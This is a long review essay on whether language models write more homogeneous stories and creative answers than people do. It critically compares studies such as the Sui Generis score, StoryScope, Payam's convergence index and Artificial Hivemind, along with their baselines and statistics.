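Propp's choice of tales probably contributed to their uniformity. Propp analyzed only fairy tales, defined in advance as types 300 to 749 in a standard index of folktales, and expected other kinds of tale to give different results. A prompt can narrow a sample in the same way. Whatever its training, a model asked for bedtime stories should produce a higher proportion of happy endings than is found in *The New Yorker*'s fiction.

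A fair test therefore needs human stories of the same genre and similar length, written to the same brief as the model's. The same coders should code both sets without knowing which is which. Comparing the model with many writers who each produce one story is better for studying collective diversity when the model might replace those writers. Comparing it with one writer who produces many stories comes closer to testing whether the model repeats itself more than a person would.

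Even then, the level of detail in the coding can hide a difference between the model's plots and the human ones. If every story in both sets has some trouble, a trial and a success, a code that records only those events gives both sets an average distance of 0. If the code is so detailed that no two events ever match, both averages are 1. Only a level of detail between these extremes can show whether the model's plots are more alike.

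## Are model plots more alike than human plots?

Researchers can also compare plots without annotating their functions first. They give a judge, either a person or a language model, parts of two stories and ask whether the same things happen in both, or give it three stories and ask which of two is closer to the third. This takes much less work than annotation, but how much detail matters is left to the judge.

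### How often a plot element recurs

In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write the ending 100 times, and none resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of the endings and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

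Their Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind") measures how rarely the events of a story recur when a model retells it:

1. Divide the story into segments of 30 or 50 words.
2. Give a model the first segment and have it continue the story 20 times. Do the same with the first two segments, the first three, and so on.
3. For each segment of the original story, ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains a similar plot segment, ignoring details such as names and specific objects. The share of yes answers is the echo rate p(i,j), where i is the segment and j is the number of segments the model had seen.
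4. Combine the echo rates for segment i into one score:

SG(i) = −Σ λ^j ln p(i,j) / Σ λ^j,

where both sums run from j = 1 to i − 1 and λ is 0.9. Matches that follow a short opening count for more, because the model had less to go on. Suppose the fourth segment of a story recurs in 2 of 20 continuations after one segment, 4 of 20 after two, and 10 of 20 after three. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.69, and their weighted average is 1.59. A higher score means a more unusual event.

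The human stories were 50 posts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote their own versions from the same Reddit prompts or from the first two sentences of each summary. In both collections, human stories scored significantly higher than either model's, and more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's. Xu and colleagues also scored 40 of Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for television plots and 1.6 for Reddit stories, so GPT-4 came up with Llama 3's plot elements nearly as often as Llama 3 did.

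A gap of 6 points is hard to translate into a rate of repetition. The highest score in the paper's printed examples is 13.82, which equals −ln(0.000001), so the calculation seems to treat an event that never recurs as if it recurred once in a million continuations. An event that recurs once in 20 continuations scores 3.00. Going from no matches to one match in 20 lowers the score by almost 11 points, while going from one match to ten lowers it by only 2.3. Much of the gap may therefore reflect how many events recur at all, rather than how often they recur.

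The number of continuations used for scoring also affects the result. In one test, the researchers built a GPT-4 story piece by piece, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates at each step. The story reached the human level when scored with 20 continuations, but with 100 it scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

The score seems to measure plot, not just wording. When Llama 3 paraphrased ten human stories, their Sui Generis scores fell by 4% on average, compared with 15% for perplexity. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's yes-or-no judgments correlated at 0.85 with the average answers of four people, while embedding similarity correlated at 0.50.

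Four people also read nine Llama 3 stories and rated how surprising each of 159 segments was. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the Sui Generis score, which is only moderate but higher than any rater's correlation with the average of the other three (0.38 to 0.49). The score also depends on the prompt. Prompts that led to low-scoring GPT-4 stories tended to lead to low-scoring human stories too (correlation 0.48).

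The method's main weakness is that it compares both human stories and GPT-4's stories with more of GPT-4's writing, so it never measures how much people's stories resemble one another. The high human scores show that models rarely produce what a person wrote, but people may still repeat one another. If 100 people finished Kafka's story, many of them might also have the policeman give directions.

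### Which of two stories is closer?

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) includes the missing comparison between human stories. It uses a task from *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), in which a judge reads a reference story and decides which of two candidates is closer to it. In the reference story of an example from the task's guidelines, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds and returns it. In one candidate, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring, and Karen later finds and returns it. The intended answer is Alex's story because, as in Anna's, somebody else returns the lost object.

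The guidelines define narrative similarity by abstract theme, course of action and outcome, and exclude names, style and concrete setting. Each judge decides how to weight the three criteria, which makes close cases difficult. Hatzel and colleagues kept only sets of summaries on which two language models disagreed, and human agreement on these was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33).

Thennal D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from WritingPrompts, with two human stories for each. Each story was 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two writers posted their stories within 15 minutes of each other, which made it less likely that one had read the other's story before writing. Ten models then each wrote two stories per prompt, within the same length limits. The models were four frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three models of about 30 billion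 parameters, and three checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86 of them. The table leaves out 36 triplets in which both candidates came from models that had not written the reference.

| Reference story | Candidates | Triplets | Judged closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | another human, a model | 11 | the model, 73% |
| Model | a human, a different model | 28 | the different model, 91% |
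| Model | a human, the same model | 7 | the same model, 100% |
| Model | the same model, a different model | 18 | the same model, 89% |

The first row is the most surprising because it suggests that a person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. But the evidence is eight triplets out of 11, and guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

To get a larger sample, the researchers had GPT-5 summarize every story's theme, events and outcome, then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method matched the human judgments 82% of the time, so they applied it to 53,240 triplets. When only one candidate came from the same source as the reference, random picks would choose it 50% of the time. The method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the frontier and mid-sized models, and 73.9% of the time for Kimi K2.5. When the reference was a human story,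 the method chose the other human story 30.8% of the time and a model's story 69.2% of the time. When the reference came from a model, it chose a human story over a model's only 9% to 17% of the time.

### A generic story in the middle

We would expect humans to score below 50% if models write something like the average human story. Imagine four human stories as the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and a model that always writes the story at the center. Each human story is about 1.4 from the model's story, but at least 2 from any other human story. The model's story is therefore the closest match to every human story, even though the model's stories don't vary at all.

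More generally, let σ² be the average squared distance of human stories from their own mean, s² the same quantity for a model's stories, and d the distance between the two means. The average squared distance between two human stories is 2σ², and between a human story and a model's story it is σ² + s² + d². The model's stories are therefore closer on average when

s² + d² < σ².

This is possible only if s² is smaller than σ², meaning that the model's stories vary less than the human ones. A model's story is closer to another of its own than to a human story when s² < σ² + d². That can happen even if the model's stories vary as much as human stories, as long as the two groups are different enough from each other. So the human score of 30.8% is better evidence of narrow plots than the models' 80% to 90%, although the argument is approximate because the scores are based on which story is closer,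 not on how much closer it is.

Thennal D K and Hatzel also compared each group of models with the human writers separately. GPT-5 judged these triplets directly, and the researchers kept only the judgments for which it reported the highest confidence.

| Models compared with the human writers | How often the other human story was closer |
|---|---|
| Four frontier models | 6.8% |
| Three models of about 30 billion parameters | 21.6% |
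| Three Olmo 3 7B checkpoints | 50.0% |

They conclude that with greater scale and more post-training, models converge on a "mean" story that resembles each human story more than human stories resemble one another. The Olmo figure does not mean that Olmo's plots are as varied as human ones, because under the formula its stories could vary little and still be far from the human average, and the judge almost never matched an Olmo story with a human one.

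The pattern fits their explanation, but the groups differ in training data and developer as well as size, so the comparison can't show that scale is the cause. These percentages may also reflect setting, tone and style as well as plot, because GPT-5 was told to compare those features before giving an overall answer. The human judges were told to ignore style and setting. This is less of a concern for the 30.8%, because it comes from summaries of theme, events and outcome.

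Among the Olmo checkpoints, the SFT model was the least self-similar, at 62.6% in the full comparison and 66.7% within its own group. The DPO and reinforcement-learning versions scored higher. This extends the earlier evidence about Olmo 3 from overall meaning to plot, and suggests that preference tuning made plots more alike than they were after SFT. The comparison can't show how much SFT had already narrowed the plots, because the researchers dropped the base model after it failed to write coherent stories within the length limit. Negative prompting and higher temperatures did little to change the overall pattern.

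The 30.8% figure comes from many triplets but only 44 pairs of human stories, all popular posts on one forum. Readers there may upvote unusual answers to a prompt, which would make the sample more varied than amateur fiction in general. A story of 200 to 300 words also has room for little more than one incident and a twist, so the result may not apply to longer plots.

The design also compares two stories by one model with stories by two different people, so it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than one person would. The result doesn't depend entirely on the shared prompt. When all three stories in a triplet came from different prompts, the judge chose human stories over model stories more often. When the reference came from a model, it still chose the human story at most 31.9% of the time.

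### Is it only a cold start?

Ghods, Liu and colleagues argue in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* that the sameness comes from short prompts. Human writers bring different experiences and ideas to a prompt, while a model given the same few words starts with the same context each time. They call this a "cold-start problem" and predict that models will write as diversely as people once they have enough context.

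One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large on two collections. In the first, models and people answered the same Reddit prompts, and the models' stories were more alike than the people's in both style and embeddings. In the second, each model read the first half of 100 different human stories and wrote the rest. Here the embedding similarities of human and model texts overlapped completely. There was also no gap between lists of the texts' key points, which GPT-4o had extracted to remove differences in style. Giving the models 30% or 70% of each story instead of half made little difference.

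But the two collections differ in more than the amount of context. The first contains several answers to one prompt, while the second contains endings to 100 different stories, which would differ even if the model ended any given story the same way every time. Testing the cold-start explanation would have required generating several endings from the same long opening.

Embeddings may also miss similarities in plot. *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty based on questions about each story's plot, setting and other features, had a model change the plots of 100 model-written stories and as little else as possible. The stories' average embedding distance from a large pool of other model stories stayed at 0.34. Changing the plot had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations on embedding distance, compared with 0.45 for a paraphrase that kept the plot. Extracting key points deals with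 the paraphrasing problem, but the key points would still differ from story to story because the stories' openings differed.

Ghods and colleagues concede much of this. In a note on the first page, they describe the paper as "provocatively written" for a class project and say the results reveal more about flawed metrics than about homogenization. They conclude only that context reduces homogenization below the level their metrics can detect. Even with the extra context, the models' stories were more positive than the human ones in both collections.

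Other studies come closer to the test that the objection needs.

| | What the models continued | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ghods and colleagues | 30%, 50% or 70% of each human story | endings to different stories |
| Xu and colleagues | openings of every length, by people and models | each original event with 20 continuations of the same opening |
| Li and colleagues | 40% to 90% of each human story | continuations of the same story and of different stories |

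In the model-written stories that Xu and colleagues tested, echo rates rose as the opening got longer. This seems to contradict the cold-start explanation, but a longer opening also leaves fewer sensible ways to continue, for people as well as models. For human stories, their method compares the continuations with the original and not with one another, so it doesn't measure how varied the model's endings are. The exception is the Kafka example, in which GPT-4 was given most of a very short story and still repeated itself.

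Li and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence against a cold start as the cause of the narrowing. Their post-trained models showed the same kinds of narrowing at all four cut points, even when given 90% of a human story. Five continuations of one opening were also more alike after DPO than after SFT. But the experiment measured rhythm, emotion and style, not plot, so plots might still become more varied with enough context.

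Very short prompts probably exaggerate how alike model plots are, because a prompt like "Write a story" leaves every choice to the model. However, Hamilton and Mimno mention in a footnote that they saw similar behavior with more complex prompts. The Reddit prompts supply a premise, and the models' plots were still more alike than the human ones. A writer who gives a model half a story will probably get a different ending from writers who give it other stories. It would take an experiment in which many people and models finish the same long openings to learn whether a second writer with the same half would get nearly the same ending, and whether two people's own endings would differ more.

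## Coding stories by narrative functions and features

If researchers code every story with the same list of functions or questions, they can show which features recur and how often. Similarity judgments may not show this, because a judge can decide which of two stories is closer to a third without saying what makes them alike.

An early example is *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which compared human and model stories by their arcs, their turning points, and how pleasant and intense events were over the course of the story. Using both expert and automatic annotation, the researchers found that human stories were suspenseful and varied in structure, while the models' stories were uniformly positive and lacked tension. The models they tested are now well out of date, but later researchers borrowed their approach to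 story arcs.

### One plot for 236 countries

In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. They added "potential" because in early tests the model often summarized existing novels instead of inventing a story.

One plot dominated the stories. The protagonist lives in a small town or returns to it from the city, and learns that the community is losing touch with its past. She organizes a festival or something similar, the town revives, and she stays. In the Norwegian version she usually also meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. In one Ghanaian version she teaches the village its traditional dances. The titles were repetitive too, with 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories titled "The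 Whispering Pines" and 23 of the 50 American titles beginning with "The Last Train".

Rettberg and Wigers describe this as a preference for stability over change, because the stories end by restoring an old way of life. In Norway's best-known folktales, by contrast, the hero Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of returning. The model's stories also keep serious conflict in the background. Soldiers appear in some of the Palestinian stories, but the characters respond with murals, olive planting and festivals. Some stories depart from the usual plot, such as Indian stories about leaving the village to get an education, although in many of these the protagonist later comes back.

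This is good evidence that one model reused a plot, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories from Norway, the United States, Palestine and Israel and sampled stories from many other countries, but they did not code all the stories. They stopped finding new kinds of content after about ten stories per country. The prompt may also have encouraged the plot, since a request for a "Norwegian story" invites a story about Norwegian heritage. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity.

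They also had no human stories written to the same prompt. Their closest equivalent to a human baseline is a newspaper's analysis of 424 films by Hallmark, an American company known for formulaic romances. In those films, 40% of the heroines returned to the small town where they grew up, so human writers can overuse this plot too, at least when they write for a studio.

### Propp's functions in Chinese web fiction

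Ma and colleagues based their 34 functions for Chinese web fiction on 100 popular novels, many of them millions of words long. The novels span five genres: fantasy, xianxia (stories of people who train to become immortal), romance, time travel and urban fiction. One of the updated functions is the "golden finger", a special power or object that replaces the donor's magical gift.

To study how models construct plots, the researchers used an opening in which an exhausted hero, Su Ye, hides from a masked stranger and suddenly loses his memory. Three models each continued it five times, and the researchers coded each continuation as a sequence of narrative functions. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, produced almost the same sequence every time. After the scene is set, the hero learns of a misfortune and responds, then either loses his memory or gets into a fight. He then meets a benefactor,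 reacts to him and gains a new power.

Ma and colleagues conclude that all three models follow rigid templates. Their published sequences support this for Doubao but much less for the others. The table shows the average edit distance between each model's five continuations, calculated from those sequences in the same way as for the dragon and healing-water tales. It also shows how often each model named the right function in a separate test.

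| Model | Average edit distance | Functions named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 0.09 | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.69 | 27% |

The continuations by Qwen and DeepSeek differed from one another slightly more than the dragon tale differs from the healing-water tale. Coding errors may explain some of that difference. With a coarser code, DeepSeek's stories would look more alike, since all five include a victory or a defeat. But at the level of detail the researchers chose, only one of the three models had a fixed plot.

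The table is also evidence against their explanation that models write similar stories because they don't understand narrative functions. Doubao and Qwen did equally well at naming functions, yet Qwen's plots were far more varied. The naming test was also small: two short passages containing ten functions.

No human writers continued the Su Ye opening, so the experiment can't show whether people would have varied more. Human web fiction is also formulaic. The researchers coded passages from the novels, sorted into six kinds of plot, such as battles, adventures and difficult tasks. At least 60% of the passages of each kind fitted a set pattern. A passage about a difficult task, for example, typically opens with the task and closes with its solution, while the steps between vary. Ma and colleagues say human writers mix in a wider range of functions, but they cite earlier work for this.

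### How StoryScope works

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, used a much larger sample and a human story for every prompt. They also let a language model draw up the list of features, where Propp had derived his functions by reading. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect 10,272 published short stories by human authors from Books3, a large dataset of books.
2. Have a model read each story and write a prompt that could have led to it. Give this prompt to five other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5), each of which writes one story. With the human originals, this makes 61,608 stories, after a few refusals.
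3. Set aside 100 prompts. Have GPT-5.1 summarize all six stories for each prompt in a standard form, with entries for characters, relationships, events, plot, setting, time and so on.
4. Have GPT-5.1 compare the six summaries for each prompt, without knowing who wrote which, and note how they differ.
5. Have GPT-5.1 turn these notes into questions with fixed answers, such as how often the story jumps in time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Merging duplicates reduced 408 questions to 304. Each question is a narrative feature.
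6. Have Gemini 3 Flash answer all the questions for every story.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell human stories from model stories by their answers alone, and tested it on prompts it had not seen. To test whether the storytelling itself differed, they left out 47 features that depended on style. With the remaining 257, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes equally, so the more numerous model stories don't dominate the result. Adding the style features raised the score only to 96.0%.

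The score was still 93.2% when the researchers compared human and model stories of similar lengths, so length did not explain the result. When they had Gemini rewrite clichés and overwrought passages in 278 of its own stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

The table gives some of the features that best separated the two groups. The figures for models are averages over all five.

| Feature | Human | Models |
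|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice decides the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Jumps in time (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Flashbacks and flash-forwards (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |

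The typical model story states its theme explicitly, follows a single tidy plot and stays close to chronological order. The evidence on chronology is the weakest, because the differences between model and human stories in Genette's category of order are only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The largest difference is in how the stories convey emotion. A model tends to describe a tightening chest and a cold sweat where a human author might write that a character was afraid. Each of these traits also appears in human stories, more than half of which have no subplots.

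### Different, or less varied?

The 93.2% shows that models tell stories differently from people, but it doesn't show that the models' stories resemble one another. A model that invented a new plot every time but always ended with a moral would be just as easy to identify.

To compare variety, Russell and colleagues measured how rare each story's combination of features was. They treated the answers as coordinates and averaged each story's distance to the 25 nearest stories in a reference set. They expressed this average as a percentile, so a story at 0.90 is more isolated than 90% of the reference set. Human stories averaged 0.71 and model stories 0.49. The human story was the rarest of the six for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

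The reference set favors this result because it contains five model stories for every human one, so a story that resembles other model stories will have many close neighbors. Human stories would look somewhat rarer even if they were no more varied than each model's. The researchers also report a measure that avoids this problem, the average distance of stories from the center of their own group. This distance was 33.2 for the human stories and 27.4 for the average model, so the human stories were about a fifth more spread out. The difference is real but not dramatic, and the measure compares thousands of human authors with one model at a time.

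These figures also fit the idea of a generic story in the middle. The center of the human stories was on average only 6.6 from the center of a model's stories, which is small compared with the spread of either group. In the earlier formula, s² + d² is about 794 and σ² is about 1,102, so a human story should on average be slightly closer to a model's story than to another human's. This calculation is rough because the formula requires squared distances and these figures are plain averages. Still, the result agrees with what Thennal D K and Hatzel found using a different method and much shorter stories.

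The way the researchers obtained their prompts weakens the comparison. The human writers never saw a prompt, while the models worked from a summary of the original story, at most 120 words long, that had to convey its "essence / theme / style". Such a summary keeps the theme and drops most subplots, so a model that follows it closely will tend to write a story with an obvious theme and a single plot. In one sample prompt, a bone specialist helps the police, and the work must challenge her detachment and change her view of the living and the dead, which comes close to requiring a resolution through inner understanding.

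Differences in story length are another problem for the list of traits, though not for the classifier. Stories by DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words, while those by the human authors averaged about 6,400. Shorter stories have less room for subplots, flashbacks and changes of scene.

The researchers looked for questions that would separate the sources, so the features are not a neutral sample of what a story can contain. Such a search will find more differences than a list written in advance would. The classifier's accuracy is genuine, because they tested it on new prompts. But the long list of contrasts doesn't mean that human and model stories differ in most respects, and distances calculated from these features give extra weight to the traits that separate the groups.

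The experiment also can't show what caused the differences, because the researchers tested five finished assistants and no checkpoints from earlier in training. Coding stories from the Olmo 3 checkpoints with the same questions could show which training stage introduces the explicit morals and tidy endings.

### Payam's audit

The five models' stories differ in their narrative features. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to identify from these features whether a story was written by a human or by one of the five models, and which one. It reached a macro-F1 of 68.4%, against 16.7% for guessing. Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in any other group's, while GPT-5.4 uses gossip more to move the plot. The classifier mostly confused Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi with one another.

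Stories by different models may be alike only because they share a prompt. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, tried to account for this using the StoryScope stories. The study covers 51,240 stories from the 10,248 prompts that all five models answered, and 213 features of characters, relationships, events, plot, suspense, time and perspective.

Payam's index compares two distances. "Same" is the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt. "Matched" is the average distance between one model's story for that prompt and another model's stories for the three most similar other prompts, as judged by embeddings. Then

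index = (matched − same) / matched.

If the matched distance is 0.50 and the same-prompt distance is 0.30, the index is (0.50 − 0.30)/0.50, or 0.40. This means that stories written from the same prompt are 40% closer together than stories written from similar prompts. An index of 0 would mean that sharing a prompt made no difference.

Across all the stories, the index was 0.409. It was highest for perspective (0.526), lowest for time (0.326), and positive for every pair of models. Removing the features that seemed most closely tied to each prompt lowered it only to 0.406. But the method for finding those features was unreliable in borderline cases, and it removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt.

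The choice of matched prompts mattered much more. On average, a prompt's embedding similarity to its nearest neighbor in the collection was only 0.668. When Payam kept only the 690 prompts that had a neighbor with a similarity of at least 0.75, the index fell to 0.250. With a cutoff of 0.80, which left 383 prompts, it fell to 0.174. The prompts that meet these cutoffs may be unusual in other ways, so closer matching may not explain the whole drop.

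Part of the 0.409, however, reflects the fact that different instructions lead to different stories. If a matched prompt were identical to the original, the two distances would be equal on average and the index would be 0, however alike the models' stories were. But even the nearest neighbors in this collection were usually prompts for different stories. Payam rated only two of 360 pairs of neighboring prompts as nearly equivalent.

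### Recoding 400 stories

Payam also tested whether the result depended on Gemini's answers. The test covered 14 of the features in 400 stories, which five models wrote for 40 prompts and the nearest neighbor of each. An AI tool proposed labels, and Payam reviewed them against the stories without seeing the prompts, the models' names or StoryScope's answers.

| Same stories and features | StoryScope's answers | Payam's answers |
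|---|---|---|
| Average distance, same prompt | 0.138 | 0.320 |
| Average distance, matched prompt | 0.253 | 0.404 |
| Index | 0.380 | 0.187 |

The index here is an average over prompts, so it differs slightly from one calculated from the distances in the table. The right comparison for the 0.187 is the 0.380, not the 0.409, because the 0.409 comes from a different sample, uses more features and is averaged differently.

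Recoding halved the index but left it above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.137 to 0.239. Among the individual groups of features, only perspective and relationships had intervals entirely above zero. The index was −0.008 for events and −0.061 for the way stories reveal information. In this small sample, a shared prompt led different models to similar narrators and relationships, but there was no sign that it led them to similar courses of events.

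It isn't clear which set of answers is better, and a single reviewer working from AI-proposed labels can't determine that. Payam's answers could contain more random errors, which would add to both distances and so lower the index. Or Gemini, which had to answer hundreds of questions per story, could have defaulted to the same safe answers, making stories look more alike than they are.

The disagreements also affect StoryScope's findings. Russell and colleagues reported good agreement between Gemini and two human annotators, with an average kappa of 0.84, but on only 12 stories. Payam's answers matched Gemini's 85.5% of the time on whether the narrator uses the first or third person, but only 34.5% on how fully the ending resolves the story, 29% on how explicit the links between events are, and 28.5% on how far the protagonist takes the initiative. Some of these disagreements are near misses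 on a scale. But the last three features are close to those behind the claim that models write tidy plots driven by the protagonist, so that claim is less secure than the 93.2% suggests.

### The missing human writers

Even with perfect coding, the index could not show that models converge more than people do. Payam left out StoryScope's human stories because their authors had not written to the prompts. StoryScope also had only one human story per prompt. The table uses invented distances to show why this matters.

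| | Same prompt | Matched prompts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Five people who keep to the prompt as closely | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Five people who stray further from it | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Five models that reuse one plot for every prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

An index of 0.40 for models would be unremarkable if people given the same prompts also scored 0.40, but it would suggest extra convergence if people scored 0.20. The last row is the most awkward case for the index, because models that told nearly the same story whatever the prompt would be as homogenized as possible but would score 0. Sharing a prompt would bring their stories no closer. The index measures how much more similar stories become when they share a prompt, not how varied they are. Payam accepts much of this, describing a positive index as convergence relative to the chosen controls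 and not as a trait of the models. Researchers have had a similar argument about baselines for models' answers to open-ended questions outside fiction.

Unlike the audit, the older study *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) includes stories by human writers. Beguš collected 250 stories from crowdworkers in 2019, before they could have used a chatbot, and 80 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Each story continues one of two short prompts about a human who creates an artificial human. The creator falls in love with the creation in one prompt, and someone else does in the other.

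In all 330 stories, by crowdworkers and models alike, the creation came about through science or technology, although neither prompt mentioned either and older versions of the tale are about a sculptor. People given the same prompt therefore converge too, but the models' themes were more alike. GPT-3.5's stories hardly differed from one another, and a majority of all the GPT stories presented love between humans and machines as a sign of social progress. Only the crowdworkers wrote about loneliness (25 stories) or replacing someone who had died. However, the models departed more often from the traditional male creator. A quarter of their stories had a female creator, compared with 10% of the crowdworkers', and 12.5% had a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3%.

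Beguš judged the themes by reading, without a fixed coding scheme, and both models are now old. But the study has the design required for Payam's index, because the two prompts are similar enough for each to serve as the other's matched prompt. Researchers could calculate the index once for pairs of people and once for pairs of models.

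## Similarity between different companies' models and its sources

The best-known evidence that different companies' models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and chose 100 to give to more than 70 models. They report detailed results for 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

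In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to different prompts usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In the paper's main example, the 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe these as forming two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

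### Which findings survive

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the baseline, pairs of answers to different prompts, is too easy to beat. Those answers have no topic in common, so answers to a single prompt will be more similar whether people or models write them. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The researchers found such pairs among the original models' answers by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each answer.

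| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labeled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (from clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (reported by Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore normal for two answers that share only a prompt, and the least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* barely exceed it. But the original same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. The new baseline could also be too strict, because it comes entirely from model-written answers. If the models all write in a similar style, their answers will look more alike even when the ideas differ.

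Models' metaphors for time form one dominant group with many rare alternatives, instead of two clusters. This contradicts the original example but partly supports the original argument. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers that the original authors shared, from 43 open-weight models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

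The choice of time as a topic also made similarity easier to find, because answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. On average across the twelve, a topic's most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude could classify.

Another of the original results is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight of the 25 models. If every model wrote in its own way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 people wrote independently.

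The finding about repetition within a model holds up best. For the 15 newer models, answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original figure. These figures don't show whether people would repeat themselves or one another less. People might also often choose "time is a river", which is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

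### Models compared with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) does have a human baseline, although for creativity tests instead of stories. It compared 102 people with seven models, each from a different developer, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. Wenger and Kenett published the research in the journal *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), but the figures below are from the 2025 version.

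People and models took the same three tests. In the Alternate Uses Task, they listed creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they started from a given word and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that came to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they named ten words that were as unrelated as possible. The researchers measured the average embedding distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers.

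| Test | Distance between people | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Alternate Uses, one-word answers only | 0.850 | 0.708 |
| Forward Flow | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Divergent Association | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on every test, even though each model's answers were about as original as a person's. The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on Alternate Uses and Divergent Association, and slightly lower on Forward Flow.

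The size of the gap depends on the answer format. Restricting Alternate Uses to one-word answers cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.14, so about half of it may have come from how the models phrased their ideas. Divergent Association, in which everyone lists ten single nouns, has the most tightly controlled format, and its gap was 0.15. The people's answers don't seem to have been unusual, since answers that other researchers gathered before chatbots were common showed similar variety.

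Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. On Alternate Uses, the distance between five Llama models from Meta was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between the models from different developers. But with so few models, this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

These results make it hard to attribute the similarity between models to shared prompts, because the people had the same prompts. But listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a story. All seven models were also fully trained assistants, so the experiment can't show which part of their training caused the similarity.

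### Are models becoming more alike?

Two studies that tracked models over time seem to disagree.

| | Patel and colleagues | *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 68, from 12 providers | 15 open-weight models, from five families |
| Releases | March 2023 to July 2026 | one per family per year, 2024 to 2026 |
| Answers per model and prompt | 1 | at least 30 |
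| Measures | embedding distance | 25, covering content and form |
| Main result | models grew closer together | models grew further apart on most measures that changed |

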